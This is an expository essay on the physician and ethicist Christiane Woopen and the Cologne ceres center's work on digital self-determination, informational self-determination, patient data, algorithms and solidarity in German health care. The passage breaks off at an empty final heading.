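# Christiane Woopen on digitalization, AI and self-determination in medicine

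## Who is Christiane Woopen, and what is ceres?

Christiane Woopen, born in 1962, is a German physician and ethicist who works on the moral and social questions that new technology raises in medicine. From 2013 to 2021 she ran ceres, the Cologne Center for Ethics, Rights, Economics, and Social Sciences of Health, a research center at the University of Cologne. Some of her work from those years is about digitalization, including health apps, wearable sensors, electronic patient records that combine a person's health data from different providers, and software that uses medical data to suggest a diagnosis or treatment to a physician. One value she keeps returning to is self-determination, by which she means that people carry out their own plans and decisions and so develop their personality according to their own values.

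### Training and offices

Woopen studied medicine in Cologne from 1982 to 1988 and then worked in the gynaecology and obstetrics department of a Cologne hospital until 1991, according to the curriculum vitae published by the Center for Life Ethics in Bonn. She began studying philosophy in 1990 at the universities of Bonn and Hagen, and received her doctorate in medicine in 1993. In 2005 she completed her habilitation, the second thesis that traditionally qualifies a German scholar for a professorship. In it she built an ethics of goods on a theory of human action and applied it to preimplantation diagnosis, the genetic testing of embryos before they are transferred to the womb. She became Professor for Ethics and Theory of Medicine at Cologne in 2009. ceres began its project on digital self-determination later, in November 2015.

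By then Woopen was already a familiar figure in German and international ethics bodies. The offices that matter most here are these:

| Years | Body | Woopen's office | What the body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | German Ethics Council | Chair | Advises the German government and parliament on ethical questions, above all in the life sciences |
| 2013–2021 | ceres | Executive director | Joins several Cologne faculties in research and teaching on health |
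| 2017–2021 | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies | Chair | Advises the European Commission |
| 2018–2019 | Data Ethics Commission | Co-spokesperson | Drew up guidelines on data and algorithms for the German government |
| Since October 2021 | Center for Life Ethics, University of Bonn | Director | Holds research projects, classes and public events on ethical questions |

Woopen was one of the Data Ethics Commission's two spokespersons. The other was Christiane Wendehorst, whom the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission goes to work* describes as a professor of civil law. The government appointed the 16 members on 18 July 2018, and they began work on 4 September, as the ministry records in *Data Ethics Commission*. They had about a year to recommend how Germany should deal with data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. Their final report of October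 2019 made 75 recommendations, according to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019). One was to sort algorithms into five levels by the harm they could do and to ban those at the top level wholly or in part. The report is weak evidence of Woopen's own views because all 16 members, including computer scientists, lawyers and a theologian, produced it jointly.

The texts on digital health also draw on work from bodies Woopen has led or sat on. In 2016 the ceres team adopted a definition of self-determination that the German Ethics Council had published in 2013, when Woopen was its chair. She was also president of the Global Summit of National Ethics and Bioethics Committees that met in Berlin in 2016. A background paper for that summit, by the Dutch researcher Rinie van Est and colleagues, is the source of a line that appears in both the ceres study and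 Woopen's 2017 speech to German doctors: individuals are becoming ever more transparent while the technology around them becomes ever more opaque. In the same speech she cited a still unpublished report by UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, on which she has also sat. None of this is improper, but agreement between Woopen and these bodies should not count as independent confirmation.

Woopen holds a Heinrich Hertz Professorship at Bonn, where she has built up the Center for Life Ethics. Much of her recent research concerns prediction. She belongs to an international group that studies what it means for people to learn their personal risk of Alzheimer's dementia before they fall ill, and the Center held an event on this "predictive turn" in April 2026.

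### ceres and its work on digital health

Woopen started ceres as a center for research, education, counseling and public outreach across departments, according to Academia Europaea's *Christiane Woopen*. Its formal founders were the Rector of the University of Cologne and five of the university's six faculties, according to re-imagine.eu's *Why europe*. The center chose three fields: aging and demographic change, health literacy (the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information), and health and society in the digital age. It chose the digital field, according to ceres' *Key Research Area*, because digital technology was changing work, private communication and health care all at once, and researchers still lacked a view of the whole.

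The center's name lists most of its disciplines: ethics, law, economics and the social sciences. The mix varied by project. The group working on digital self-determination combined philosophy, psychology, sociology, health economics, medicine and survey research methods. Björn Schmitz-Luhn, a lawyer, managed the center alongside Woopen. She also took part in more clinical work, and her publications include research on a telemedicine program for people with type 2 diabetes, a trial of webcams in neonatal intensive care units, and a study of how the very old use digital devices.

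ceres brought its digital theme to a large audience on 19 February 2016, with a conference in Cologne on digital transformation and the future of society. About 500 guests came, as Mertz and Jannes (2016), in *Digitale Transformation*, report. Health was one subject among several, next to work, personal relationships and consumption. In her opening remarks Woopen distinguished three degrees of change:

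- *transitions*, in which one state develops gradually into another;
- *transformations*, which alter an area of life deeply in both form and content;
- *disruptions*, which replace the principles on which something works.

Woopen said that, precisely because of such changes, politics, scholarship and public debate should work together to strengthen citizens' self-determination, protect their privacy, and increase justice and solidarity. In closing, she described how digitalization leads to networking and networking to automation, which raises the questions of whether machines can replace people and what people would not want to lose. She wanted forward-looking regulation but warned against too much of it. She said it remains up to human beings to define a good life.

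Other speakers were less sure that medicine had come far. Paul Schmücker, who works on medical informatics, said people spoke of "Health 4.0" when the health system had only just reached "Health 1.2". He pointed to missing standards and to systems that passed information poorly between institutions. The forum on digital health concluded that everyone concerned should come together before anyone develops or introduces a new technology.

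Two and a half years later, ceres hosted a meeting on medicine alone, the annual conference of the Academy for Ethics in Medicine, the German professional society for medical ethics. It ran from 13 to 15 September 2018 under the title "Medizin 4.0". Woopen and Schmitz-Luhn signed the welcome text in ceres' *Medizin 4.0* (2018). They began with the technology's promise for treatment, prevention, nursing and the participation of people with impairments, and then named three groups of questions.

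The first heading was health, illness and individual self-determination. It covered how the concepts of health and illness change, and what rights, claims, duties and new demands arise for the individual. The second, interactions in therapy and nursing, covered how digitalization affects the roles of doctors and nurses. The third covered justice, solidarity and governance, and included fair access to digital health services that the community pays for.

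The program shows how concrete these questions had become. Erik Hahn, a professor of private law, spoke on whether patients keep a right not to know when an algorithm calculates their risk of disease. Christoph Schickhardt and Eva Winkler, from the National Center for Tumor Diseases in Heidelberg, asked whether patients and doctors have a moral duty to make treatment data available for learning and research. Another talk covered socks that monitor people with dementia. On the last day Woopen chaired a panel on how much room digital medicine leaves for ethics, with speakers from the health ministry, a patients' organization, the medical profession, a health insurer and a medical software company.

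### Informational self-determination

Several of these debates rest on a right that has no article of its own in the German constitution. West Germany planned a census for 1983, and citizens lodged constitutional complaints against it. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on them on 15 December of that year. The judges started from the general right of personality and considered what it requires once the state has computers. German courts derive that right from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of one's personality.

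In outline, the judges reasoned that automatic data processing makes it possible to store details about a person without limit, retrieve them within seconds and combine them into a profile that the person cannot check. People who do not know what others know about them will start to adjust their behavior and may, for example, stay away from a political meeting. This harms both them and democracy, which depends on citizens who act freely. No item of personal data is trivial in itself, because its importance depends on what someone can link it to and use it for. The judges concluded that the right of personality includes the authority to decide, in principle, about the disclosure and use of one's own data, which they called the right to informational self-determination.

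Parliament may restrict this right through a clear and proportionate law where an overriding public interest requires it. The judges upheld most of the census questions but struck down rules that would have let officials pass the answers on for other purposes. The government held the census in 1987, under a new law.

Woopen told the doctors in 2017 that the right to informational self-determination is the right to decide who may learn what about oneself, and when. The ceres team used the term a little more widely, to cover the practical ability to control one's data as well as the legal entitlement. At the 2016 conference, the legal scholar Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, who later wrote with Woopen on digital data in prevention, said that the 1983 judgment had strongly shaped German law but that lawyers had not dealt intensively with data for some twenty years. She doubted that the right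 works well in daily life, and asked how people who give consent can foresee what will follow from it and how one person can take on an internet monopolist. She said that we click our self-determination away. She also thought that two basic principles of data protection, collecting as little data as possible and using it only for the stated purpose, had become absurd or impossible to keep.

That is a serious difficulty for medicine, where researchers often find a new use for data long after a patient has agreed to the first one. It also helps explain why ceres looked for a broader concept, digital self-determination, which includes control over data. It concerns a person's plans and decisions wherever they involve the conscious use of digital media, or depend on the existence of digital media or how they work.

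### The three main texts

*Digitale Selbstbestimmung* (Mertz, Jannes et al., 2016) defines digital self-determination and reports a survey of German internet users. It is the earliest of the three texts that can support an account of Woopen's views. It was written by Marcel Mertz, Marc Jannes, Anna Schlomann, Enza Manderscheid, Christian Rietz and Woopen. Woopen and Rietz led the project. Woopen worked on the concept with Mertz and Jannes, while Schlomann and Rietz were responsible for the survey. The first version appeared in August 2016 and the second in November 2018.

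Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, paid for the study of how much control people have over their data. ceres' project page, *Digital Self-Determination*, describes the study as funded by Telekom, while Telekom's *increasing customer confidence thanks to transparency* describes it as commissioned. Telekom's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, also gave a keynote at the February 2016 conference, while the project was still running, and urged the audience to see digitalization as a great opportunity. Telekom itself holds data on millions of customers, but the survey results did not flatter such companies, and Telekom responded by publishing a one-page summary of its privacy information.

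Woopen wrote the second text, *Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen* (Woopen 2017), alone. It is the script of a speech she gave to the German Medical Assembly, the yearly parliament of the country's doctors, in Freiburg on 24 May 2017. The speech sets out three goals that digitalization in health care should serve, and the script lists no funder. It is the best of the three sources for her own opinions because no co-author had to agree to its wording.

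*Algorithmen in der digitalen Gesundheitsversorgung* (Jannes, Friele and colleagues, 2018) examines where medicine uses algorithms and which ethical questions follow. Marc Jannes, Minou Friele, Christiane Jannes and Woopen wrote the study, which came out in November 2018, two months after the Cologne meeting. An English edition, *Algorithms in Digital Healthcare* (Friele, Jannes and colleagues, 2019), followed in September 2019.

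The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation linked to the media group Bertelsmann, commissioned this study. In her 2017 speech, Woopen had already used the foundation's figures on what doctors think of well-informed patients. In the foreword, Brigitte Mohn and Uwe Schwenk of the foundation say that discussion should start from the opportunities, but that society must also decide where to draw "red lines". In its English summary, the foundation adds that many patients fear computers can give only general recommendations that miss their individual situation, and that doctors are often skeptical when they cannot tell which data a result comes from. The foundation wanted the study to provide a factual basis for public debate on both worries and to begin a longer program of work on the ethics of digital health.

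## What does digital self-determination mean?

The ceres team first looked for an existing definition of digital self-determination. They searched databases in philosophy, medicine, psychology, economics and the social sciences, and judged 237 articles relevant based on their titles and abstracts. Mertz and colleagues report that none contained a full definition. Some of the work on "digital self-determination" dealt with narrower topics, such as how indigenous peoples in Canada can take part in digital life. The team therefore built its own concept, starting from self-determination in general.

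### From autonomy to the digital case

The ceres team took its general definition of self-determination from the German Ethics Council's 2013 opinion on genetic diagnosis. Under this definition, self-determination means that people carry out their own plans and decisions and so develop their personality. It is based on autonomy, the basic human capacity to reason for oneself, exchange reasons with others and decide responsibly. The team chose this definition because an interdisciplinary group of experts had produced it, and because people can use it without first settling a deep philosophical theory.

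In this vocabulary, autonomy is a feature of human beings as a species, and self-determination is how an individual puts it into practice. Someone can have all the mental and emotional abilities that self-determination needs, and no illness that interferes with it, but circumstances can still make it impossible or very hard. An example would be a patient of sound mind who has no smartphone and whose clinic takes bookings only through an app.

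Digital self-determination adds only the condition that a person consciously uses digital media or depends on them. "Digital media" includes phones, wearable sensors, apps and anything else that runs on digital processes. Including dependence matters in medicine because a patient who has never opened a health app may still depend on the hospital's software. It also makes the concept very broad. Marcel Mertz, who helped develop the concept, later conceded that it might just be an analysis of self-determination in general.

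### The seven components

The team used conceptual analysis, which splits a concept into simpler ones and tests whether each is necessary by leaving it out. For example, philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Without "justified", a lucky guess would count as knowledge. Likewise, a component belongs to self-determination if, without it, we would have to call actions self-determined that we otherwise wouldn't. The team identified seven components in three groups.

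| Group | Component | Meaning | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence | Being able to find, understand and judge the information that matters for a decision | Finding and judging advice on protecting a computer from malware |
| Knowledge | Informedness | Knowing the opportunities, risks and consequences of an action, and what others may know about oneself | Knowing which data a smartphone stores and who stores them |
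| Knowledge | Values | Largely conscious beliefs about what is good, right or worth pursuing | Ranking friendship above privacy on a social network |
| Freedom | Choice | Having more than one option that circumstances really allow | Keeping fitness data on one's own device instead of in a cloud |
| Freedom | Voluntariness | Being free from strong outside pressure and from inner compulsion | Not having to join Facebook to get information from colleagues |
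| Freedom | Formation of will | Being able to weigh options and settle on an aim and the means to it | Choosing a phone for its cost, performance or data protection |
| Realization | Action | Carrying out the decision, which may mean leaving something undone | Adjusting privacy settings, or staying off social networks |

The groups correspond to three features of autonomy. People need knowledge to justify their actions, freedom to be responsible for them, and realization to have any effect on the world.

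A person has a choice when there is more than one option, but the choice is voluntary only if nothing pushes them hard towards one of them. Mertz (2022) used this difference in *Mehr Freiheiten, aber auch mehr Fremdbestimmung*, a lecture at the University of Kassel, to argue that more freedoms do not necessarily bring more self-determination. People can now post flattering photos on Instagram, an option that earlier generations lacked, but their wish to post may come from social pressure or from the service's system of rewards, which they may not understand.

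### A patient with heart sensors

In her 2017 speech, Woopen asked the doctors to imagine life after a heart attack. Would they want to be as safe as possible and wear sensors that detect trouble early and message their physician, or would they rather not think about their health all the time? She used the question to illustrate only values. Neither she nor the ceres team spelled out the other six steps here, which apply the study's definitions to the same patient.

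Competence would mean that the patient can wear and charge the sensors and tell a serious warning from a loose contact. To be informed, the patient would have to know what the sensors can miss, who receives the readings, and whether anybody reads the messages at night. Woopen's own question about values has no correct answer, since the same device may calm one patient and keep another constantly worried.

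Choice requires a real alternative, such as regular check-ups without sensors. If the clinic offers none, even a well-informed patient has no choice. Even with an alternative, the decision may not be voluntary if relatives insist or the patient's own fear is overwhelming. Financial incentives can also put pressure on patients. The Rheinisches Ärzteblatt (2017), a regional medical journal, described a 2015 Ethics Council conference on how measured data can turn into norms, for example when people must walk 10,000 steps a day to keep a cheap insurance rate. A discount for wearing heart sensors could work the same way. It is less clear whether the discount would make the decision involuntary, because the ceres team counts only especially strong or manipulative influences.

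The patient must also be able to weigh safety against peace of mind and decide, which may be too much to ask in the first days after a heart attack. Finally, the patient acts by wearing or refusing the sensors. The team also counts authorizing a system to start a process as an action. That fits this case well, because the patient agrees once and the device then sends each message by itself. The team did not say how long such an authorization lasts or how easily the patient must be able to withdraw it.

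### Determinants and privacy

Components belong to the meaning of the concept. Determinants are causes that make a person more or less self-determined in fact. The team sorted them into three kinds:

- *technical*, such as access to devices, data security and the available forms of consent;
- *sociocultural*, such as the law, an employer's rules, education and the habits of friends and family;
- *personal*, such as motivation, trust, habits and earlier bad experiences.

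Without values, a self-determined action would have no aim. Factors such as personality traits may influence which values someone forms, but we can understand what a self-determined action is without mentioning those traits. The team drew its determinants from the literature and its own discussions and did not claim that the list was complete.

For the heart patient, a poor mobile connection would be a technical determinant and the physician's attitude a sociocultural one. Augst, Laemmerhirt and Schubert describe how some physicians resist data from patients' own consumer devices, which seem to compete with their diagnostic work, while others readily use them. If the cardiologist ignores the readings, the patient gains little from a good decision.

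The team treats privacy as a separate concept, neither a component nor a determinant of digital self-determination, for two reasons. First, someone who publishes a blog post may act with full self-determination, although nothing about the act is private. Second, a company that secretly collects a person's data intrudes on their privacy, although the person has taken no self-determined action. The two concepts are still closely related, because protecting privacy is one reason to value digital self-determination and many self-determined decisions concern private things. Informational self-determination, by contrast, falls largely within digital self-determination, though it also covers paper files.

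### Dignity and a flourishing life

The study's moral argument starts from human dignity. People can set their own ends and choose how to reach them. By doing so, they develop their personality and can lead a life they themselves consider successful. Others should therefore not hinder this development without reason. Digital self-determination deserves the same respect because it is self-determination in one field.

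The words "without reason" place the burden of justification on whoever interferes, but they do not settle which reasons are good enough. A clinic that insisted on heart sensors could cite the patient's safety, and the argument alone would not show that the clinic was wrong. The argument also gives more direct support to a duty not to interfere than to a duty to help, for instance by paying for devices or training. The ceres team accepted that a definition cannot show why society should protect and promote digital self-determination. It added more specific reasons, including protection against manipulation, psychological well-being and the risk that people without digital skills lose out at work and in education.

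Mertz stated this limit more strongly in 2022, saying that the concept alone provides no ethical justification. People can, for example, spread hate speech in a digitally self-determined way. The seven components only describe what deserves respect, while dignity and these further reasons explain why it does.

Two years after her speech to the doctors, Woopen placed self-determination within a broader account of ethics. Her 2019 talk to Germany's network for evidence-based medicine, *Digitale Transformation und ethische Verantwortung*, began with Aristotle's remark that every action seems to aim at some good. She then described the subject of ethics as the good, flourishing life, including the life of an individual, in single actions and over the years, and the life of a society with its institutions and cohesion. Her slides list nine principles, with human dignity first, autonomy second,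 and data protection and privacy eighth.

A flourishing life is similar to the successful life in the ceres study, but broader. In the study, each person judges what counts as success. A society also needs some shared standards, and Woopen's list includes solidarity, democracy and sustainability. The slides contain no rule for conflicts between the principles. They use "autonomy" to mean being informed and having control over who, what, when, why and what for, which is mostly informational self-determination in the ceres study's terms.

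### What internet users told ceres

The team also surveyed 1,056 internet users aged 15 and over about these matters through an online panel from 15 to 25 January 2016. The sample was representative by age, sex and education. The percentages combine those who agreed and those who tended to agree.

| Statement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Some online services can access personal data unnoticed | 91% |
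| It is important to have an overview of which of one's data are available online | 91% |
| Individuals should be able to influence how companies reuse data | 88% |
| One cannot find out which companies or state bodies store personal data | 85% |
| It is often too cumbersome to find out which data about oneself are stored online | 84% |
| Most companies pass customer data on to other companies | 82% |
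| Politicians should protect citizens from risks on the internet | 76% |
| It is easy to find information on protecting one's data | 47% |

In the best-known result, 91% of respondents agreed that certain services *can* access data unnoticed, though only 46% agreed outright and another 45% tended to agree. In its summary, the team wrote that 91% believed data *are* accessed unnoticed, and Deutsche Telekom repeated this. That is a stronger claim than the one respondents were asked about, which is plainly true.

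On voluntariness, 86% said that people decide for themselves how much they use digital media, but 74% said that anyone who does without them is shut out of many areas of everyday life. Both can be true if people are free to refuse digital media but are disadvantaged when they do.

A few questions related to medicine. Only 14% of respondents used electronic health services at least occasionally. Doctors were the most trusted to handle personal data conscientiously, at 83%, compared with 42% for insurance companies and 19% for social media providers. The 2018 version of the study added a chapter on wearable devices. Of those surveyed, 43% liked the idea of a device that tells them every day whether they have moved enough, but only 30% of those aged 65 and over did. More than half (55%) thought such daily feedback could make people feel watched.

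These results are weak evidence about patients, because the team did not ask who was ill. A healthy person's view of a step counter may be a poor guide to what they would want after a heart attack. An online panel also leaves out people who do not use the internet, although the definition covers them when they depend on digital systems. People can trust a doctor with their data without trusting a device the doctor recommends. The researchers noted that the figures do not explain why people held these attitudes.

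The survey also did not measure how self-determined anyone was. Mertz explained that the team used the components to group the questions by theme and did not test whether the answers captured them. The survey ended three days before the literature search did, so the questionnaire cannot have drawn on the complete search.

### How much knowledge is enough?

Informedness comes in degrees, and no patient can know everything about a heart sensor. When matters become complex, people rely on intuition and rules of thumb, and eventually on trust in place of the knowledge they lack. Mertz and colleagues at ceres did not require complete knowledge, but they did require "a certain degree" of informedness and a minimum ability to understand and assess information. They did not say how much of either is enough.

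That is partly reasonable. A patient needs to know more before accepting an implant than before trying a step counter, and the team said that the components become specific only when one looks at a particular person. But the concept includes no test that a physician could use to decide whether a particular patient has understood enough.

Trust is the harder problem. Suppose two patients know equally little about the sensors, but one trusts a cardiologist who has explained the risks honestly and the other trusts an advertisement. If trust can replace missing knowledge, both might count as sufficiently informed, even though only the first has good grounds for trust. None of the seven components requires such grounds. One solution would be to require that patients know enough to judge whom to rely on, which is easier than understanding the device.

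Values raise a similar difficulty. The study counts a belief as one of a person's values if the person would largely affirm it once aware of it. Someone whose wish for constant monitoring came from clever marketing could easily pass that test. The team admitted that values were still a "black box". It did not know how people come to their values about digital media, or whether some values damage self-determination.

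The study concludes that only comprehensive education of users can make digital self-determination attainable, and it calls for more transparency about where data go. But education may not be enough, because better-informed users would still face the same long terms and conditions. In the study's own survey, 74% of respondents said they often did not read these, even though they felt they should, and most found it too cumbersome to learn what others stored about them.

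### Later use and criticism

The most thorough criticism comes from Mertz, who helped develop the concept. In his Kassel lecture, he said that the Ethics Council's definition might not convince everyone and might rest on too many assumptions, including cultural ones, and that the team had engaged too little with the philosophical literature. He also said that some components might be unnecessary and others missing. The team had hardly discussed whether some components should weigh more than others for a particular technology, and had offered no proper example of the concept in use. He still thought the concept could help to diagnose where practice falls short of an ideal, or to organize research from different disciplines.

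Mertz did name one outside use, a 2017 report on big data and health in which UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee drew roughly on the concept. Woopen has sat on that committee, so the report is weak evidence that people who had no part in developing the concept found it persuasive.

The term has spread further. Max von Grafenstein holds a professorship for "Digital Self-Determination" at the Berlin University of the Arts, according to an author note by von Grafenstein, Gerber and Grassl. But other scholars have often based their work on different ideas. *What Constitutes Experiences of Autonomy in Digital Technology Use* (2026), a review of a very broad literature, relies on self-determination theory, a psychological theory in which autonomy is a need that technology can satisfy or frustrate. That approach is better suited to measuring what users experience than to deciding whether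 a contented user was properly informed.

*Selbstbestimmung in der digitalen Welt* (Wessler, Haffner and Rinke, 2018) takes three dimensions from the same theory (autonomy, competence and relatedness to others) and extends them from individuals to groups. *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination*, by Remolina and Findlay, also brings communal responsibility into the debate about access to data. The ceres concept treats society mainly as a set of conditions that help or hinder the individual. Yet the heart patient cannot decide alone which sensors the health system pays for, or which rules the manufacturers of those sensors must follow.

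## What should digitalization do for patients, doctors and research?

Woopen gave her fullest answer in her 2017 speech to the German Medical Assembly. She cared most about the responsibility to realize opportunities, and she told the doctors not to expect a speech mainly about limits, such as data protection. She wanted these opportunities realized within four "guardrails": the patient's self-determination, privacy protection, evidence-based quality of treatment (including patient safety), and solidarity.

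If opportunities come first, a hospital needs a reason to leave useful data unused. Woopen cited a 2017 article in which Jones and colleagues attributed millions of deaths and billions in avoidable health-system spending to lost health data. Any such estimate rests on assumptions about what researchers would have learned from the data, but her argument does not depend on an exact number. She then set three goals: more self-determined patients, a better partnership between doctor and patient, and a health system that learns from everyday care.

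### Patients with access to all their data

Woopen saw no reason why patients who want all their own health data should not get them without excessive technical hurdles or a doctor present. She said an electronic record that keeps everything in one place can save lives and help patients take part in their treatment and keep to it. Patients could also add their own notes or report how they feel after a therapy. But Germany's national system was so slow that companies, insurers and clinics had begun to set up separate records, and Woopen hoped doctors would not one day have to deal with 150 of them.

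She expected the doctors to object on data protection grounds. She replied that patients' control over their data also counts, and that there are better ways to protect data than to protect patients from themselves. She proposed the highest possible technical barriers, such as blockchain, and penalties so harsh that employers, insurers or advertisers would gain nothing from misuse. Blockchain is a doubtful choice because it makes entries hard to change or delete but does not keep them secret, and penalties deter only people who expect to be caught.

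Access also helps patients only if they can understand what they read. Woopen wanted schools to teach the necessary skills, and she wanted medical training to prepare doctors to explain health data and its analysis. She thought an authorized body should mark trustworthy health websites, and that the state shared responsibility for this.

### A partnership between doctor and patient

Woopen did not believe that technology would make doctors unnecessary, although she quoted the investor Vinod Khosla's 2012 forecast that it would replace 80% of them. She was more worried about how doctors treat patients who arrive well informed, and cited several figures to support this.

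| What Woopen told the doctors | Source she named |
|---|---|
| Over 60% of health professionals expect digitalization to have medium to strong effects on the doctor-patient relationship | "360 Grad" study by Apobank, a bank for health professionals |
| More than half of doctors in private practice find informed patients at least problematic | Gesundheitsmonitor 2016, which she cited from the Bertelsmann Stiftung |
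| 45% agree that patients who inform themselves often develop inappropriate expectations, which burden doctors' work | Gesundheitsmonitor 2016 |
| About half of more than 3,000 patients in the US, Britain and Germany name privacy, conversation and eye contact as decisive for a good relationship | Nuance study, 2015 |
| About half of Germans have insufficient health literacy | A recent representative study, not named |
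| Doctors spend six minutes with a patient on average | None |

Woopen took the doctors' answers as a sign that paternalism, the attitude that the doctor knows best, had not disappeared. She asked by what standard the expectations were "inappropriate". We cannot tell from the survey, because it recorded how doctors saw their patients and not what the patients had asked for. Some of the complaints may have been fair, since Woopen herself said nobody checks the quality of what "Dr. Google" provides.

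In the partnership she had in mind, the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes knowledge of their own life. Many call this shared decision-making, but Woopen preferred "participatory treatment process" because treatment involves more than decisions. Frosch and colleagues found in 2012 that patients hold back when a doctor seems authoritarian or short of time, and when they fear the doctor will think them difficult. A six-minute consultation is too short to change that, and Woopen said the care system would have to change deeply. She warned that if software one day gives good answers and also takes more time with patients, doctors will soon lose out. Their advantage lies in human contact, but only if they want well-informed patients.

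### A health system that learns

A learning health system is a cycle in which hospitals and practices record what happens in everyday care, researchers structure and analyze the data, and doctors use the findings to treat the next patients. Woopen gave the example of a drug that does very well in a clinical trial but may fail or even do harm under everyday conditions. Once patients leave the practice with a prescription, nobody really knows whether they take the drug correctly, or at all.

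Data from everyday care also cover people whom researchers seldom accept into trials, such as old patients with several illnesses, who often take many drugs at once. These patients therefore benefit less from medical progress. Woopen argued that large data sets could at least provide some information on how these drug combinations work.

However, these data show correlations, which may not be causal. In *Algorithms in Digital Healthcare*, Friele and colleagues give the example of people who regularly drink expensive red wine and have less heart disease. The wine may not be the cause, because people who can afford it also tend to live with less social stress. Similarly, if doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, those patients will die more often than others, and the drug will look dangerous even if it helps.

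The study cites Gerd Antes, a German statistician and advocate of evidence-based medicine, who criticizes people who work with big data for often neglecting the usual principles of research. A large amount of data does not make up for a missing hypothesis or a biased sample. The study also cites Antes's point that human experts draw distinctions using hypotheses and theories, which they keep adjusting, while algorithms are limited in their ability to do this.

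Woopen had likewise told the doctors that correlations are not causes, and that interpreting them takes expertise about the context and the assumptions behind the data. She thought researchers who examine correlations critically can use them to plan clinical trials, so she and Antes need not disagree about method. Old patients with many illnesses are a harder case, because the trial that should follow may never take place. Their doctors would then have to act on the correlation alone or ignore it, and Woopen did not say how strong it would have to be for them to act on it.

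### Who decides about clinical data?

A learning system needs data from a great many patients, and Woopen told the doctors that it includes seeing clinical data as a public good. This idea conflicts with a patient's right to informational self-determination if the patient refuses to share their data.

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Health data meet the first condition, since a thousand researchers can analyze the same file, but not the second, because a hospital can easily restrict access to it. By "public good," Woopen seems to have meant something closer to a moral claim, that society as a whole should benefit from the data. That leaves open whether society may also take the data without consent.

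She mentioned three ways to bring the two ideas together: patients could donate their data, a trustee could manage the data for them, or researchers could use the data in anonymized form. She added that, according to studies, many patients are willing to provide anonymized data.

Anonymity is the least secure of these. Suppose a research file omits names but lists a woman's year of birth, region, rare diagnosis and date of operation. A neighbor who knows about the operation may be able to find her entry and read the rest. Friele and colleagues list such re-identification as a threat to informational self-determination, and report that many experts already think nobody can guarantee anonymity any more. A learning system increases the risk, because researchers want to link data from hospitals, pharmacies and wearable sensors over many years, and every link makes a person easier to recognize.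 They also have to match new entries to old ones, so they replace names with codes instead of removing every connection to the person. This method, called pseudonymization, protects patients less than anonymization.

A donation gives researchers permission to use data but does not make the data safer. Woopen later gave up the term "data donation" and preferred to speak of data sharing. In an interview, Bundesdruckerei's *Data-driven research needs ethics and a systematic approach* (2021), she called the old term misleading and sometimes manipulative. Someone who donates a kidney no longer has it, while someone who shares data keeps them and can still demand that others correct or delete them. But deletion is possible only as long as somebody can tell which data belong to whom, so patients cannot have both complete anonymity and the right to have their data deleted later.

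The trustee is the most developed of the proposals. In the 2021 interview Woopen combined it with "meta-consent", in which patients decide in advance how they want researchers to ask for their consent. A patient might allow all cancer research but want to hear about each genetics project. An independent trustee who knew these preferences would release data for the cancer projects and contact the patient about the genetics projects. Woopen wanted the trustee to represent the patient's interests rather than act as a mere database or a go-between for patients and researchers.

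This fits self-determination well, because patients can choose how much they want to decide. But it reduces the risk of re-identification only if the trustee also controls what researchers can do with the data. Institutions that hold data do not always act in patients' interests. Friele and colleagues describe a British hospital that passed a large amount of patient data to the AI company DeepMind, which infringed the patients' privacy rights even though it required no re-identification. In the interview, Woopen mentioned proposals for new rules, including a ban on unlawful de-anonymization, and certification and transparency duties for trustees.

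Woopen considered sharing data for research an act of solidarity but thought that calling it a duty goes too far. She made an exception for cases where a very important goal absolutely requires a particular person's data. She gave no example, and it remains unclear who would decide whether a goal is important enough.

### Nudges, bonuses and a duty to be healthy

In 2017, Woopen warned about pressure on people's decisions as well as threats to their privacy. She said that personalized advertising, commercially driven recommendations and nudging, which steers choices without forbidding anything, can corrupt decisions that should rest on a person's own values. She also said that people do not think for long about what is convenient. She did not explain how to tell a harmful nudge from a useful one, such as a reminder to take a tablet.

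She also feared for democracy. She told the doctors that whoever has the data has the power, and that this power was gathering in a few Silicon Valley companies that pursue their own ideas of how people should live. She wanted the rules to be set democratically. She suggested a United Nations treaty on data protection and a World Health Organization system for monitoring the safety of health apps. She also suggested that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, create a plan for sharing the profits from big data.

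In *Digitalization and health*, a Deutsche Telekom interview from her years at ceres, Woopen described insurers abroad that award points for steps recorded by wearable devices. She asked why steps should count but not, for example, meditation for mental health. An insurer that rewards only one of them is partly deciding what health means. Such bonuses also weaken solidarity, since people who cannot walk far pay more than those who can.

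Friele and colleagues asked whether people might one day be obliged to collect data on their vital signs to help doctors detect diseases early and to reduce the cost of treatment. They did not predict such an obligation, but one could plausibly develop. If most people wear a sensor and receive a discount, those without one pay more and may begin to look irresponsible.

In the speech, Woopen said that bonus systems and data-based insurance rates should not undermine Germany's solidarity-based health system. She then added that "freedom is more important than health", but gave no argument for it. In context, the more plausible reading is that society should not pressure people for the sake of their health. The literal claim is hard to defend, because a severe illness can take away most of a person's freedom.

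Woopen's later ranking of values is less clear. In April 2023 she gave a talk titled *Über Hochmut und Demut einer Medizin der Zukunft* (On the hubris and humility of a medicine of the future) in Cologne at the annual meeting of TMF, the umbrella organization for networked medical research in Germany. In her slides, she placed health and freedom side by side among the goods that make action possible at all. The slides alone do not show whether she had given up her earlier claim.

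The talk was about the shift from diagnosis and treatment to prediction and prevention. "The healthcare system in Germany is not prepared for this," Woopen said, according to a TMF press release (2023). On her slides, she asked whether one has a future with or without cancer, psychosis or dementia, and listed what may depend on the answer, including work, insurance, family planning and where to live. She contrasted medicine that emphasizes relationships and participation with medicine that presumes to define a healthy life and treats life as a sum of data.

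Another principle in the slides is that people who cannot or do not want to take part should suffer no serious disadvantage. This test is easier to apply to a bonus than the sentence about freedom is. A discount of a few euros would probably pass it, but a doubled premium would not.

### Health data law up to 2026

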